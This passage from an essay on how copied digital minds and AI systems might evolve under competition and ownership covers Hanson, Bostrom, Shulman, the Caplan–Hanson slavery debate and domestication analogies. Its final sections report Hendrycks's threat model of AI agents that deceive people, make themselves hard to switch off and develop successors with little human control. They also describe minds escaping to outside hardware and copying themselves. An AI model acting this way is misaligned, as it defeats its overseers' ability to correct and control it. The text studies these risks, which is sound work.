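Over many rounds, he expects the lineages that succeed to be those with the best long-term financial return on all their investments, including copies, skills and even leisure. Lineages that copy too little end up with a smaller share of both wealth and population. Those that copy too much because they like having copies become more numerous for a while, then fall behind in both.

This is consistent with the 89 percent in the worked example, because the ordinary minds there spend 90 percent of their income on things that bring in nothing. Suppose two lineages each start with enough money for ten copies. The eager lineage puts everything into copies, many of them poorly employed, and earns 5 percent a round. The careful one puts half into copies and half into training and other investments, and earns 10 percent. It starts with five copies against ten, but by the fifteenth round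 it is twice as rich and has slightly more copies. Hanson's prediction therefore requires competitors who invest patiently. If they prefer to enjoy their income, eager copiers may keep their lead indefinitely.

Selection among uploads would work against some common human desires. Hanson thinks the desire for children may be the hardest value to change in uploads, but he expects children to be a poor investment because a copied adult can usually offer a fresh perspective at much lower cost. A population descended from uploads that were eager to copy themselves might have lost most of its interest in having children.

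Attitudes to death would also shift. Suppose a copy might earn a fortune but will more likely run out of money and be evicted from its hardware by its creditors. Minds that regard eviction as no worse than forgetting a party can take chances that minds who regard it as death will turn down. Hanson, however, expects evolved minds to avoid large stakes in any one period, while accepting risk over the long run. For example, a gamble that doubles a lineage's wealth half the time and otherwise cuts it to 40 percent has an average gain of 20 percent, but one win and one loss leave the lineage with 80 percent of what it had.

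Hanson relied on Hansson and Stuart (1990), *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, for the general claim that values evolve toward maximum sustainable growth. In their model, people's preferences determine how much they work, save and consume, and population adjusts to the result. In the long-run equilibrium, everyone has the preferences with the highest biological fitness that resources allow, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People save at the "golden rule" rate, which gives the highest permanently sustainable consumption, as if they gave every future generation's well-being the same weight as their own. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, recommended the paper to anyone on a mailing list who wondered whether our descendants will want what we want.

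The model fits actual people poorly. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, observes that rich Western countries save well below the golden-rule rate, though some Asian countries come closer. Risks that strike everybody at once may explain part of the gap. Collins is more interested in the result that harsh environments select for people who like to work and save, and so end up with few inhabitants and a lot of capital per person. Hansson and Stuart suggest this may be why regions with hard winters escaped subsistence living first.

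Two features of the model depend on parents making their own decisions about offspring. If an owner decides instead, the preferences that spread most are those that lead the owner to make copies, and saving for later generations is only one of many that might do so. The population may also be smaller than resources can support. In the earlier example of the contract lawyer, a single owner stopped at 400 copies to keep the wage up, although the market could have supported 800.

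### Consent without desire

Hanson's neutral lawyer consents to copies without wanting them. In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted by Econlib, Hanson likewise assumes only that enough ems are "willing to copy themselves" to fill new jobs. Another lawyer might want copies but refuse to create any who would have to live on 25 a day.

People can also consent to being copied because they are indifferent to the copy. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of a later book by Bostrom, one commenter argues that egoists who do not identify with their copies would agree to copying with almost no assurance about how the copies will live. The commenter suspects that many such people exist today. Their indifference is nearly the opposite of wanting offspring, but it would spread just as well under a system that requires only the original's consent, because the copies would inherit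 it and could agree to further copies on equally bad terms.

The rarer it is for minds to consent to being copied, the more selection employers need to find those that do. Another commenter in the same discussion dismisses the idea of breeding workers who would donate everything to their employer. The commenter argues that a competitive low-wage economy only requires minds willing to create copies that earn low wages, and that if many people are already willing, employers need little selection to find them. Values might then change much less than the word "evolution" suggests.

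When investors pay for copies, eagerness beyond consent brings diminishing returns. Suppose contract lawyers earn 50 a day and two equally skilled lawyers would accept 45 and 20. Both will agree to every copy that a lender offers at 50, so the second lawyer gains nothing from being more eager. Her eagerness matters if the wage falls below 45, or if the lender cares how much of the wage is left for repayment. Being willing to pay for copies, rather than merely agreeing to them, is an advantage only when a mind has money of its own to add. Under full ownership the law does not require consent, and willingness helps a lineage only if it improves the work.

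### Fitness-maximisers and the things people enjoy

Bostrom's 2004 paper is more about what might disappear than what spreads. He contrasts minds that maximise their own reproduction with "eudaemonic" agents, which are conscious and do some things purely because they enjoy them. He describes two ways the eudaemonic agents could lose, but doesn't claim that either will happen.

In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads copy themselves widely and then begin to outsource parts of their thinking. An upload can rent one module to do its accounts, another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to examine its goals and manage its life. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so uploads benefit from standardising. Uploads who insist on doing their own arithmetic are less efficient and fall behind. The result could be an immensely productive society with nobody in it whose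 welfare matters. Bostrom allows that roughly human-sized bundles of abilities may be the most efficient, but sees no compelling reason to count on it.

In his other possibility, the workers remain conscious but their lives are bleak. Humour, love, games and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, or at least accompanied things that did. In a different economy, the fittest life might consist of endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

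One hope is that play and art would survive as signals. Peacocks grow extravagant tails because only healthy birds can sustain them, and wit may serve a similar purpose in people. Bostrom is sceptical, partly because much animal display serves to attract mates, and uploads reproduce without them. Having an auditor inspect a mind directly, where possible, would also take fewer resources than a performance. Some signals, such as the ceremonial destruction of wealth, would be little loss if they disappeared.

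Eudaemonic agents could lose in two ways. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers but with a shrinking share of the population and its wealth. Their survival depends largely on whether they can keep their property, and Bostrom doubts they could do so forever against more efficient rivals. He adds that the sides in a war over resources would probably not match the two types exactly. Some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side, and they would be safe if minds can verifiably and permanently commit to an alliance.

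These models all assume that uploads choose to copy themselves. If owners choose instead, people who would make thousands of copies of themselves for their own satisfaction lose their head start. The two bleak scenarios mostly remain, because neither depends on minds wanting copies. A firm that owns a digital lawyer can replace her arithmetic with a cheaper module without asking her, and will prefer a version that doesn't miss having holidays. She is also more exposed than a self-owning hobbyist with savings, who can keep paying to run while her share of the population shrinks, because an owned mind runs only as long as its owner pays.

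On the other hand, people pay for jokes, conversation and company, and a mind that supplies them would gain copies because it has kept some of the traits Bostrom fears could be lost. But this demand protects only traits that buyers can notice. If a comedian that enjoys its jokes and one that feels nothing are equally funny, buyers will choose the cheaper one, so it will be copied more.

Competition between owners could also reintroduce the drive to expand. Bostrom similarly argues that a state that protects leisure at home will lose ground to others that maximise output, so selection then operates between states. Imagine two firms whose digital workers each earn 1 above running cost per round, with copies again costing 1. One firm's managers reinvest 40 percent in copies and the other's reinvest 10 percent. Starting from equal numbers, the first firm owns 92 percent of all the minds after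 ten rounds. Selection has favoured managers who want more copies, while the minds themselves can be as neutral about copying as Hanson's lawyer.

Bostrom concludes that only a single authority at the highest level could control such a process. *ems evolve* (2017) similarly argues that worries about the evolution of emulations require only enough decentralisation to leave doubt about whether a central government can strongly enforce its rules. The age of emulations may well be short, but these worries do not depend on it lasting.

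### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman also expects competition to spread a willingness to die for one's copy lineage. He argues that groups of minds with this trait, which he calls superorganisms, could get far more work out of the same hardware. People work well below their best when they are tired, bored or distracted. A group could save the lawyer's state when she is sharpest, start a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, one copy could read the case files, and the group could then save that copy's state and divide the remaining work among new copies made from it.

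Experiments might bring larger gains, because the improvements accumulate. A group could teach millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software in ways that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the group would have to be able to delete failures and reuse their hardware. Some improvements would work only on copies of the mind they were developed on, which would give that lineage an advantage its rivals could not adopt.

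Willingness to be deleted when other copies survive may not be very unusual. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects. Even a mind that cares only about its own descendants has a reason to encourage solidarity among them. If A creates B and C and cares about them equally, A's wishes are best served when B and C care equally about each other. A government could forbid these superorganisms, but Shulman expects that countries allowing them would grow faster and fear war less. Losing 90 percent of the population in a nuclear exchange would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but for a superorganism it would resemble routine deletion and replacement.

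Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs* that most of the economic gains need only property rights, contracts and trade. An em can agree before copying that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long faced a comparable threat, because they could starve if their farms didn't yield enough food. The arrangement would favour minds that accept such terms peacefully, but this takes much less selection than producing minds devoted to a group. Ems would need property rights anyway, to keep copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a family of copies would require little more.

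Hanson also thinks shared values have larger drawbacks than Shulman supposes. Copies that work at different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps returning to a single version gets a worker who is good on average but worse at each task than a specialist, and it innovates less. Human minds have already evolved over a long time to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. In both species and organisations, loyalty is strong on small scales and much weaker on large ones. He expects copies of one intensively trained em to fill whole occupations and to cooperate somewhat better as a result, but sees no reason for this to extend to an entire civilisation.

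Contracts seem well suited to ending a copy's life at an agreed time. They are less obviously suited to Shulman's experiments, in which a copy would have to agree to probable insanity, or to secrets that no court can protect. How far self-sacrifice spreads may therefore depend on how much of the economy consists of work that contracts handle poorly. Neither Shulman's argument nor Hanson's gives an advantage to the wish for more copies. Shulman's groups refrain from excess copying when restraint is more profitable, and Hanson's ems must be able to pay for their hardware.

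An owner with the right to delete copies can start a new copy of a lawyer for every task and delete her an hour later, whatever she thinks about personal identity. Lineages that willingly accept deletion are then copied more only to the extent that reluctant minds work worse or try to escape.

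## The history of slavery in the dispute over owned emulations

An owner who can copy a mind without its consent still needs the copy to do useful work. In 2016 Hanson and a fellow economist, Bryan Caplan, argued on their blogs for several weeks about how owners would get emulations to work. Caplan expected a large majority of emulations to be effectively slaves, with little human personality, but Hanson saw no good reason to expect this of most emulations. Both appealed to the history of human slavery. That history also offers some evidence on how ownership affects population size, because some owners grew richer whenever the people they held had children.

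### Caplan's argument

Caplan began with a critical review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib. Hanson had assumed that firms would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans. Caplan asked why those firms wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint.

In July Caplan set out the full argument. He expected that neither most people nor the law would see emulations as human. The first owners would decide which brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in, and with no moral or legal barrier, they would do whatever was most profitable. Caplan thinks an owner's only remaining selfish reason to treat workers well would be not knowing how much the workers can do.

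He had explained why this matters in an earlier reply on Econlib. An owner who threatens to execute everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile has to execute 90 percent of the workforce. Owners who can't tell laziness from inability end up punishing many workers who can't do better, so they mix in rewards. Copying would remove most of the guesswork. A firm could run a few dozen copies of its digital lawyer, tell each one that its life depends on excelling, and record the results. If the copies manage twelve contracts a day, the firm can order every later copy to draft twelve a day under threat of punishment.

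Enslaving emulations would cost owners even less if the emulations were docile. In *Robin's Turing Test*, a post on his blog Bet On It, Caplan recalls that slaveholders sent rebellious people to "breakers" because owners of docile workers need not spend resources on frightening them. He also sees nothing that would end the arrangement later, because kindness costs more as the number of emulations grows, and minds chosen for docility are unlikely to organise a revolt. Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, so he regards this as good for humans and no loss to anyone else.

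None of these steps requires a mind to want copies. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reports Caplan's view that "ems own nothing", which would leave them unable to pay for copies even if they wanted them. Bill Woolsey, a commenter on Econlib, wondered why the population would then become so large, since he saw no reason for human owners to use resources on more emulations than their purposes required. Another commenter, Mark Bahner, answered that a billion extra researchers could do a lot for solar power or cancer treatment. Either way, in Caplan's world the population stops growing when humans run out of profitable uses for it.

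### Motivation, debt and demand

Hanson's first objection, in *Caplan on Age of Em* on his blog Overcoming Bias, was that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour. He thought the best guide to emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody uses torture to make them work. Caplan replied that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit and quickly built a bomb in fear of their lives. Hanson noted that Soviet and Nazi forced labour generally had low productivity, and Caplan answered that the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. The bomb is a striking example, but nobody knows how well the scientists would have worked without fear.

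Hanson argued in *My Caplan Turing Test* that owners would put docility ahead of other qualities only if rebellions were frequent and costly, which would make slave labour expensive. Choosing extremely docile minds to prevent rebellions would probably sacrifice some creativity and initiative, making the labour less valuable. He allowed that emulations might be more submissive and hard-working than people are now. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and they were still recognisably human.

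Caplan had told Hanson to read the literature on slavery, and Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* summarises what he found. It treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which owners have combined in four ways.

| Package | What the owner controls | How a digital lawyer might work under it |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Nearly everything, often through threats of pain | The firm dictates each task and punishes her for falling short |
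| Mixed control | The job, but few details of how she does it | She runs her own cases and keeps a small share of the fees |
| Debt | A fixed payment, a share of her income, or both | She chooses her clients and pays the firm every month |
| Ransom | Nothing, once someone has paid | She and her associates buy out the firm |

Owners typically used full control in galleys, silver mines and cotton fields. They relied more on mixed control for domestic servants and for complicated jobs that needed the worker's attention. Enslaved people in southern American cities often paid their owners a fixed sum plus a percentage of what they earned. Hanson expects emulations to do mostly complex jobs. He concludes that full control would suit a few of these jobs, but that for the rest "Debt should be good enough", because a lender can collect much of what an owner could without damaging motivation as slavery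 does.

Some illustrative numbers show how much that damage matters. Running the digital lawyer costs 20 a day, and watching an owned copy costs the firm another 2. If owned copies draft 10 percent fewer contracts than free ones, getting a free lawyer's normal daily output from them costs the firm 22 ÷ 0.9, or about 24.40. A free copy who needs no watching can then keep up to 4.40 a day and still be cheaper. But if threats raise output by 10 percent, the same work costs 22 ÷ 1.1, or exactly 20, and a free copy could compete only by keeping nothing. Caplan and Hanson's dispute is about this small difference in output. A commenter on Hanson's post made a similar point about wages close to subsistence. If a copy earns only 0.1 percent more than it costs to run, monitoring that costs another 0.1 percent uses up the entire profit.

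Hanson also thinks that the demand for slaves matters much more than the supply. If the law allows slavery and somebody enslaves a single productive emulation, its copies could fill every job where slavery is profitable. This weakens his argument in *Caplan Debate Status* that, because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Even if most volunteers insisted on good terms, by Hanson's own reasoning a firm would need just one person who was deceived, desperate or coerced.

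### Slow owners and fast minds

Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Caplan's July post, doubted that owners would know their workers as well as Caplan supposed. Emulations may run far faster than human brains. If a human owner checked on the workers once a day, an ordinary emulation would go three or four years of its own time between inspections, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. The top managers, who run faster still, would go something like millennia between inspections.

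Tests on a few dozen copies are reliable only if the task stays much the same for all that time, and contract law would change. A lawyer can also hide poor work in a clause that nobody reads until there is a dispute. McCluskey therefore expected firms under close human control to lose to firms whose managers had more discretion, or to companies founded by emulations. He asked what would stop emulations from founding such companies and growing rich before humans could react. In Caplan's scenario, the law would have to stop them, and whoever enforced it would have to be fast enough to notice what they were doing.

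Slaveholders could run estates from a distance. According to Higman's *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (1986), most enslaved people in the rural British Caribbean belonged to absentee owners, who relied on managers living on the estates. Owners of fast minds could likewise appoint fast overseers. But a sugar harvest is easy to count, and the plantation managers were free men with salaries. A fast overseer would itself be an emulation, so owners would have to trust it for years at a time or appoint another overseer to watch it. McCluskey expected such managers to feel for their workers much as human managers do, but the history of plantations suggests something worse. Hanson observes that distant ownership often made slavery harsher, because local managers were rewarded for immediate production and had little reason to care how long enslaved people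 lived.

### How well Hanson's history holds up

Several of Robin Hanson's historical claims are wrong or doubtful. Bradley Hansen, an economic historian who said he had no idea what an em was, listed them in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016). The clearest error is Hanson's claim that enslaved people made up about 10 percent of the population of the American South. The share was 34 percent in 1790 and 32 percent in 1860, according to census figures compiled by the economist Jenny Bourne. In South Carolina it was 57 percent in 1860. Bradley Hansen gave Tennessee's 25 percent as the lowest share in any Southern state, but that minimum is too high if the border states are included, since the share was 10 percent in Missouri and under 2 percent in Delaware.

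Enslaved people were a large majority in the Caribbean sugar colonies, so an economy in which owners own most of the workforce is possible. Hanson's description of slaves as "usually a minority" tends to obscure this. However, most of the work there was of the kind he thinks suits full control. Higman finds that field labourers made up almost three-quarters of the enslaved workforce in the British Caribbean.

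Hanson asked why Southern slaveholders did not turn the people they owned into debtors, and suggested either that credit markets failed or, more plausibly, that full control was especially productive on plantations. Bradley Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets, which financed slave purchases. There is also a legal explanation. Bourne reports that no Southern state allowed enslaved people to make contracts, and that by 1860 most had banned owners from freeing anyone within the state. A planter who would have gained by selling a woman her freedom on credit often could not legally do so. Slavery's persistence is therefore weak evidence that it was efficient. If lawmakers forbade owners to free digital minds, ownership could likewise continue after it stopped being useful.

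*The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) estimates that emancipation raised total American output by 9.1 percent, raised the welfare of the formerly enslaved by roughly 1,200 percent, and wiped out slaveholders' profits. Agriculture became less productive, but freed people moved to the North and into manufacturing and services, which more than made up for the loss. These estimates support Hanson's belief that slavery wastes talent. They give less support to his confidence that competition would end slavery, because slaveholders had no reason to give up their profits for gains that would go to other people.

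The evidence on docility is divided. Hanson found no data on what buyers paid for docility, but Bourne lists lower prices for people with a record of running away, stealing or working slowly, and buyers in Louisiana could cancel a purchase if the person turned out to run away often. Buyers also paid 40 to 55 percent more for skilled workers. Slaveholders gave some people cash bonuses, garden plots or an early end to the day, and in Louisiana some enslaved people ran businesses with money they controlled. Caplan can accept most of this. He attributes the better treatment of artisans to their owners' ignorance of what they could produce, and expects copying to end that ignorance.

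### One law, opposite results

The two economists said little about how slavery affected the number of enslaved people. Hanson remarked briefly that enslaved populations usually shrank unless wars brought in new captives, and that the American South was unusual in raising enslaved people from birth. Only about 6 percent of the Africans whom traders had landed in the Americas by 1808 had gone to North America, yet by 1825 the United States held 36 percent of the hemisphere's enslaved people. Bourne puts the South's enslaved population at 1.1 million in 1810 and 3.95 million in 1860. It grew about 2.6 percent a year, doubling every 27 years, and nearly all of the growth came from births.

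In the British Caribbean, by contrast, the enslaved population shrank after Parliament ended the slave trade to its colonies in 1807, within a year of the American ban. Higman reports that it fell from 775,000 to 665,000 by 1834, a loss of 14 percent. Barbados was the only major sugar colony where it did not decline. Before 1807, the enslaved populations of most of these colonies had grown only because ships kept bringing more captives.

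The sex ratio explains part of the difference. Caribbean planters preferred men for field work, and in the last decades of the trade ships carried 150 to 180 men for every 100 women. By about 1815 most colonies had more women than men, but the survivors of the trade were aging. In Demerara-Essequibo, part of what is now Guyana, the average age rose from 25 to 30 between 1817 and 1832, while the share of children under ten fell from 22 to 19 percent. In the United States the sexes were more evenly balanced and death rates were lower, which Bourne attributes partly to climate and partly to crops.

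Sugar was by far the deadliest crop, and the clearest evidence comes from Louisiana. In the 1850s, the enslaved population of its sugar parishes would have shrunk by about 13 percent without new purchases, while the enslaved population of the whole country grew by 23 percent. Neither the voyage from Africa nor unfamiliar diseases can explain this, because the sugar planters bought American-born people from other states. They bought about two men for every woman and worked them up to eighteen hours a day during the boiling season. Nearby cotton parishes, where malaria was just as common, had no shortage of children.

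Hanson explains the usual decline of enslaved populations differently. He thinks that through most of history interest rates were probably too high for owners to invest in raising children. High rates greatly reduce what a newborn is worth to an owner. If a worker of eighteen is worth 1,000, the prospect of having that worker in eighteen years is worth 416 today at 5 percent interest, 180 at 10 percent, and only 38 at 20 percent. These figures don't account for the cost of food or the risk that the child will die, and nearly half of the children born into American slavery died before they were fifteen.

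Interest rates can't fully explain this. Louisiana's sugar and cotton planters could borrow in the same markets, but deaths exceeded births only among the sugar planters' workers. Babies also had a positive price in both the United States and the British West Indies, usually 5 to 10 percent of the price of a grown man, so even sugar planters had some reason to welcome births. But they had a stronger reason to buy men and work them hard, as long as traders could supply more. Owners didn't want the population to shrink, but it shrank because of what they found profitable.

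### Owners, mothers and the dispute over breeding

Once Congress closed the Atlantic trade, American slaveholders had to rely on births for new workers. Slave prices rose, which is why some slaveholders had supported the ban. Many in the older states of the upper South, such as Virginia, had more workers than their land needed and sold people to the cotton states. The historian Michael Tadman, whose estimates Bourne cites, calculated that about 200,000 people per decade moved from the upper to the lower South between 1820 and 1860, most of them sold by their owners. Bourne also puts the share who moved with their entire plantation at 84 percent. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the number of people sold is still in dispute.

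Abolitionists accused slaveholders of breeding people for this market. In their 1974 book *Time on the Cross*, the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman used large datasets to attack the belief that slave labour was inferior, and portrayed slaveholders as businessmen who looked after valuable property. In a separate essay, Engerman suggested that leaving couples alone might be the best way to raise the birth rate. Bourne likewise says that researchers have found little evidence of breeding, and that slaveholders encouraged families to promote stability.

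*Slave Breeding* (Sutch, 1986) argues that owners did breed slaves, on a scale that probably raised population growth. Sutch defines breeding as interference by owners in enslaved people's sexual lives that was meant to increase births and did so. This definition is much broader than the stud farms described in abolitionist pamphlets, and it accounts for some of the disagreement over whether breeding happened. Historians have found no mention of specialised breeding farms in thousands of surviving letters by slave traders. There is much better evidence that owners rewarded mothers, punished women who had few children, and broke up childless marriages.

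A significant fraction of formerly enslaved people interviewed in later life described arranged marriages or forced sex. Maggie Stenhouse remembered men whom owners hired out to father children: "They was weighed and tested."

Sutch also examined 2,588 farms in the 1860 census. On farms that held at least one enslaved woman, women outnumbered men by more than 1.2 to 1 on average, and by more than 1.3 to 1 in the states that sold people to the rest of the South. The men who would have evened the ratio were on farms with a single enslaved worker. Farms where women outnumbered men by two or three to one had the most children per adult. In the selling states, these farms had over a third more children per adult than farms with equal numbers of women and men. Sutch reads this as a sign that larger slaveholders wanted as many children as possible from a given number of field workers.

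The census can't show what the slaveholders intended. Small farmers who could afford only one worker may usually have wanted a man, which would leave more women on the larger farms even if no owner planned to breed slaves. Sutch acknowledges that a surplus of women doesn't prove forced matings, since many women had husbands on neighbouring farms. He concludes that only a minority of slaveholders interfered in this way, and that most women probably did not suffer systematic and repeated sexual abuse. But every woman knew that what an owner did to others could legally happen to her. The best protection was to marry early and have many children within the marriage, and most women did.

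This makes it hard to say who was responsible for the births. A woman who married at eighteen and had seven children might have wanted a family or feared what would happen without one, and her owner profited in either case. Enslaved women's fertility in the decades before the Civil War was close to the biological maximum, but that doesn't show how much of it was their own choice.

The Fugitive Slave Law of 1850 made it possible to test whether enslaved women or their owners controlled how many children the women had. The law made the free Northern states less safe for people who escaped, so it increased the distance to freedom by more in some places than in others. *Resisting Oppression*, a 2009 paper, predicts that women would have fewer children the farther they were from freedom if they controlled their own fertility, and more if their owners controlled it. That paper and Allen's *The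 Promise of Freedom* (2015) both find that women had fewer children when freedom was farther away, which suggests that the mothers had control. Allen finds no such pattern among white children, children born before the law, or enslaved children with white fathers. The last result supports this interpretation because women probably had the least say over those pregnancies.

Nobody knows how large that group was. Hanson put it at 1 to 2 percent of births, but Bradley Hansen cites interviews in which as many as 10 percent of formerly enslaved people said their father was white when the interviewer was African American.

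### Births and copies

Slaveholders who wanted more workers from births had to wait years before the children could work, and they depended on women who had their own aims. The owner of a digital lawyer can copy it and put the copy to work the same day, so the interest rate hardly affects the decision. Copying also does not depend on a mother, who might choose to have fewer children if freedom became more distant.

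Copying also removes a conflict that held back growth in the sugar colonies. Planters there paid most for strong men, who suited the work, but a workforce with more men had fewer births. With digital minds, the best worker is also the best one to copy. The copy keeps the original's skills too, so each copy of a digital lawyer is already a lawyer. A slaveholder might pay 50 percent more for a carpenter, but the carpenter's children had to learn the trade from the beginning. Births under slavery therefore did little to make valued skills more common, even where owners picked out men for their build.

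Owners of emulations may behave more like sugar planters than cotton planters. Sugar planters could work people to death because traders sold them replacements. An owner with a stored copy of the lawyer can replace a worn-out copy more cheaply and reliably than any slave trader could replace a person, and loses only what that copy has learned since it started. A self-interested owner therefore has less reason to look after each copy than a slaveholder in Virginia had to look after a child who would be worth hundreds of dollars.

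The history of slave resistance applies in part to digital minds. Enslaved people worked slowly, broke tools, ran away and sometimes rebelled, and slaveholders never fully stopped them. Southern counties required white men, including many who owned no slaves, to serve on patrols, so slaveholders did not bear the full cost of control. Even so, as many as 15,000 people escaped to freedom in the decade before the Civil War. A digital mind cannot prevent its owner from making another copy, but it can still do bad work on purpose or try to escape. A person who escaped from a plantation deprived the owner of one worker and perhaps of future children, while a digital lawyer who reached hardware outside her owner's control could make as many copies of herself as she could pay for, all of them free from the owner.

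## Domesticated species and the dispute over whether AI is bred

Enslaved people kept some control over how many children they had, but farm animals have almost none, because people choose which of them breed and with which mate. By the later nineteenth century, some people already defined domestication by human control over reproduction, according to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, and many modern definitions still do. By that definition, a digital mind is domesticated if its owner decides whether to copy it.

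Domesticated populations can become enormous. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of mammals on Earth. Cattle became so numerous because people bred them for beef and milk, not because cattle want calves more than bison do.

An animal's numbers fall when people stop wanting its work. Tractors and cars replaced working horses in the early twentieth century, and the number of horses on American farms declined for decades. Mares were as fertile as before, but farmers stopped breeding horses whose feed cost more than their work was worth. The competing owners of the digital lawyer stopped at 800 copies for the same reason. Horse numbers later recovered somewhat as more people kept them for riding and sport. A digital population could shrink faster than the horse population did, since an owner can switch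 off a copy the day it stops being profitable.

### Losing the ability to reproduce

A hen that goes broody stops laying, sits on her eggs for about three weeks and then looks after the chicks. In the wild this is how she leaves descendants. On an egg farm it keeps her from leaving any, because machines hatch the eggs and breeders prefer the daughters of hens that lay all year. Modern laying breeds such as the White Leghorn seldom go broody. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary hens lay 300 eggs a year and broody ones lay 240. A breeder who keeps only hens that lay at least 270 will get rid of broodiness, as far as it is heritable, even without considering maternal behavior.

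Turkeys are a more extreme case. Breeders selected for breast meat until the males of commercial breeds became too heavy to mate safely, so farms inseminate the females artificially.

Many strains of beer yeast have lost most of their ability to reproduce sexually. Wild yeast can form spores and mate, which helps it survive when food runs out. Brewers take live yeast from one batch and put it into the next, where it multiplies by budding. Mutations that damaged sexual reproduction did no harm in the vat, so they accumulated without brewers selecting for them. Wine yeasts, which spend much of the year outside the winery's tanks, have kept more of the ability.

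Banana growers chose sterile plants because people prefer fruit without seeds. They grow new plants from offshoots, and nearly all exported bananas now come from the Cavendish, a small group of almost identical clones. These plants reproduce very poorly without help, but growers have made a huge number of copies of them.

If a digital mind's desire for copies of itself made it less useful to its owner, that desire could disappear, as broodiness did in laying hens. If the desire made no difference, it could decay, as the ability to reproduce sexually did in domesticated yeast. Neither would happen at a firm that makes every copy from the same stored version.

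The comparison with domesticated animals is weaker when it comes to ability. A hen can lose the ability to raise chicks and still lay well, because laying depends little on raising chicks. Copying software takes ordinary computer skills, which are among the things owners pay for. A breeder might produce a digital programmer with no interest in copying itself, but could hardly produce a good programmer that doesn't know how to copy software.

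### Animals that get away

Some domesticated animals escape and do well. *What do we owe feral animals?* defines feral animals as descendants of domestic ones that live in the wild and reproduce without deliberate human oversight, control or support. They are typically not tame, and a separate feral population can change physically and genetically over time. Biologists usually treat becoming feral as domestication in reverse, but if people tame a feral horse, its offspring may grow up as ordinary domestic horses.

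The boundary between domesticated and other species is blurry. Boudry and Friederich note that many people regard the cat's domestication as incomplete at best, because most house cats choose their own mates. Rats and house sparrows live on human food and shelter, although nobody breeds them. Biologists call such species synanthropic. In *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely accept a complaint that their definition erases the difference between synanthropic and domesticated species. The difference is still worth keeping when asking who drives population growth, because if people lost all interest in both turkeys and rats, commercial turkeys would disappear within a generation, while rats would survive wherever there was rubbish.

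Once nobody manages their breeding, animals leave descendants only if they can reproduce by themselves. Suppose a thousand laying hens escape with some cockerels, and ten of the hens still go broody and raise six chicks each. The other 990 leave their eggs to go cold. The flock falls to sixty young birds, all with broody mothers, so a trait found in 1 percent of the hens may be common a generation later. If no hens had gone broody, the flock would have died out.

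The same thing would happen faster with minds, because copies inherit everything. Suppose a data centre holds a million docile minds and ten that would copy themselves if they could. If those ten reach outside hardware, the escaped population will consist entirely of them and their descendants. Breeding for docility makes an escape less likely but has little effect on what the escaped population is like.

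### Does competition breed selfish AI?

Present AI systems have owners, as livestock do. The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks this will not keep them harmless. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) traces the danger to firms that give AI agents more and more of their work. A careful firm forbids its agents to break the law, while a less careful one tells them not to get caught. The less careful firm's agents have more options. They may rarely use them, but they do better when they can cheat without getting caught, so their owner prospers and other firms copy the design.

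Oversight meanwhile declines because it costs money. An agent that has placed advertisements for a year without a mistake gets a vaguer brief, and later perhaps a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back lose to their competitors. Agents that can deceive people or make themselves hard to switch off gain further influence, and eventually AI systems develop the next generation with little human control. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning they have no motivation to cooperate with humans. Even if some developers built altruistic systems, less altruistic ones would outcompete them.

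In most of this story, owners do all the copying, and no agent needs to want offspring. An agent that breaks the law to raise its employer's profits isn't selfish in the usual sense, though its employer may be. Hendrycks worries that the agent could use the same skills, such as deceiving people and acquiring power, just as well for its own aims if it had any.

Hendrycks also expects this evolution to be fast, with several AI generations passing in minutes. That seems doubtful while owners do the selecting. Suppose an agent willing to cheat earns twice as much on one job in twenty and the same on all the others, which gives it a 5 percent advantage. If copying follows earnings, such agents need 142 rounds to grow from one in a thousand to a majority, as the eager minds did in the earlier example. Copying takes no time, but owners have to find out which agents earn more. If they compare results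 every quarter, 142 rounds take about 35 years. The process could be much faster if AI systems did the comparing or the advantage were larger.

### Selection by people who look ahead

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but doubt that much follows from this. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along dimensions such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Animals that vary slightly, inherit from one or two parents and succeed or fail because of their own features sit near one corner. Slime moulds, growing empires and computer viruses that copy themselves unchanged sit further away. The further a population is from that corner, the less its future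 resembles that of a typical wild species.

AI differs in several ways from the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so a useful technique can spread to other lineages without the lineage where it originated gaining any descendants. New systems often differ greatly from old ones, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. Most importantly, people choose which systems to keep, with some idea of what they want.

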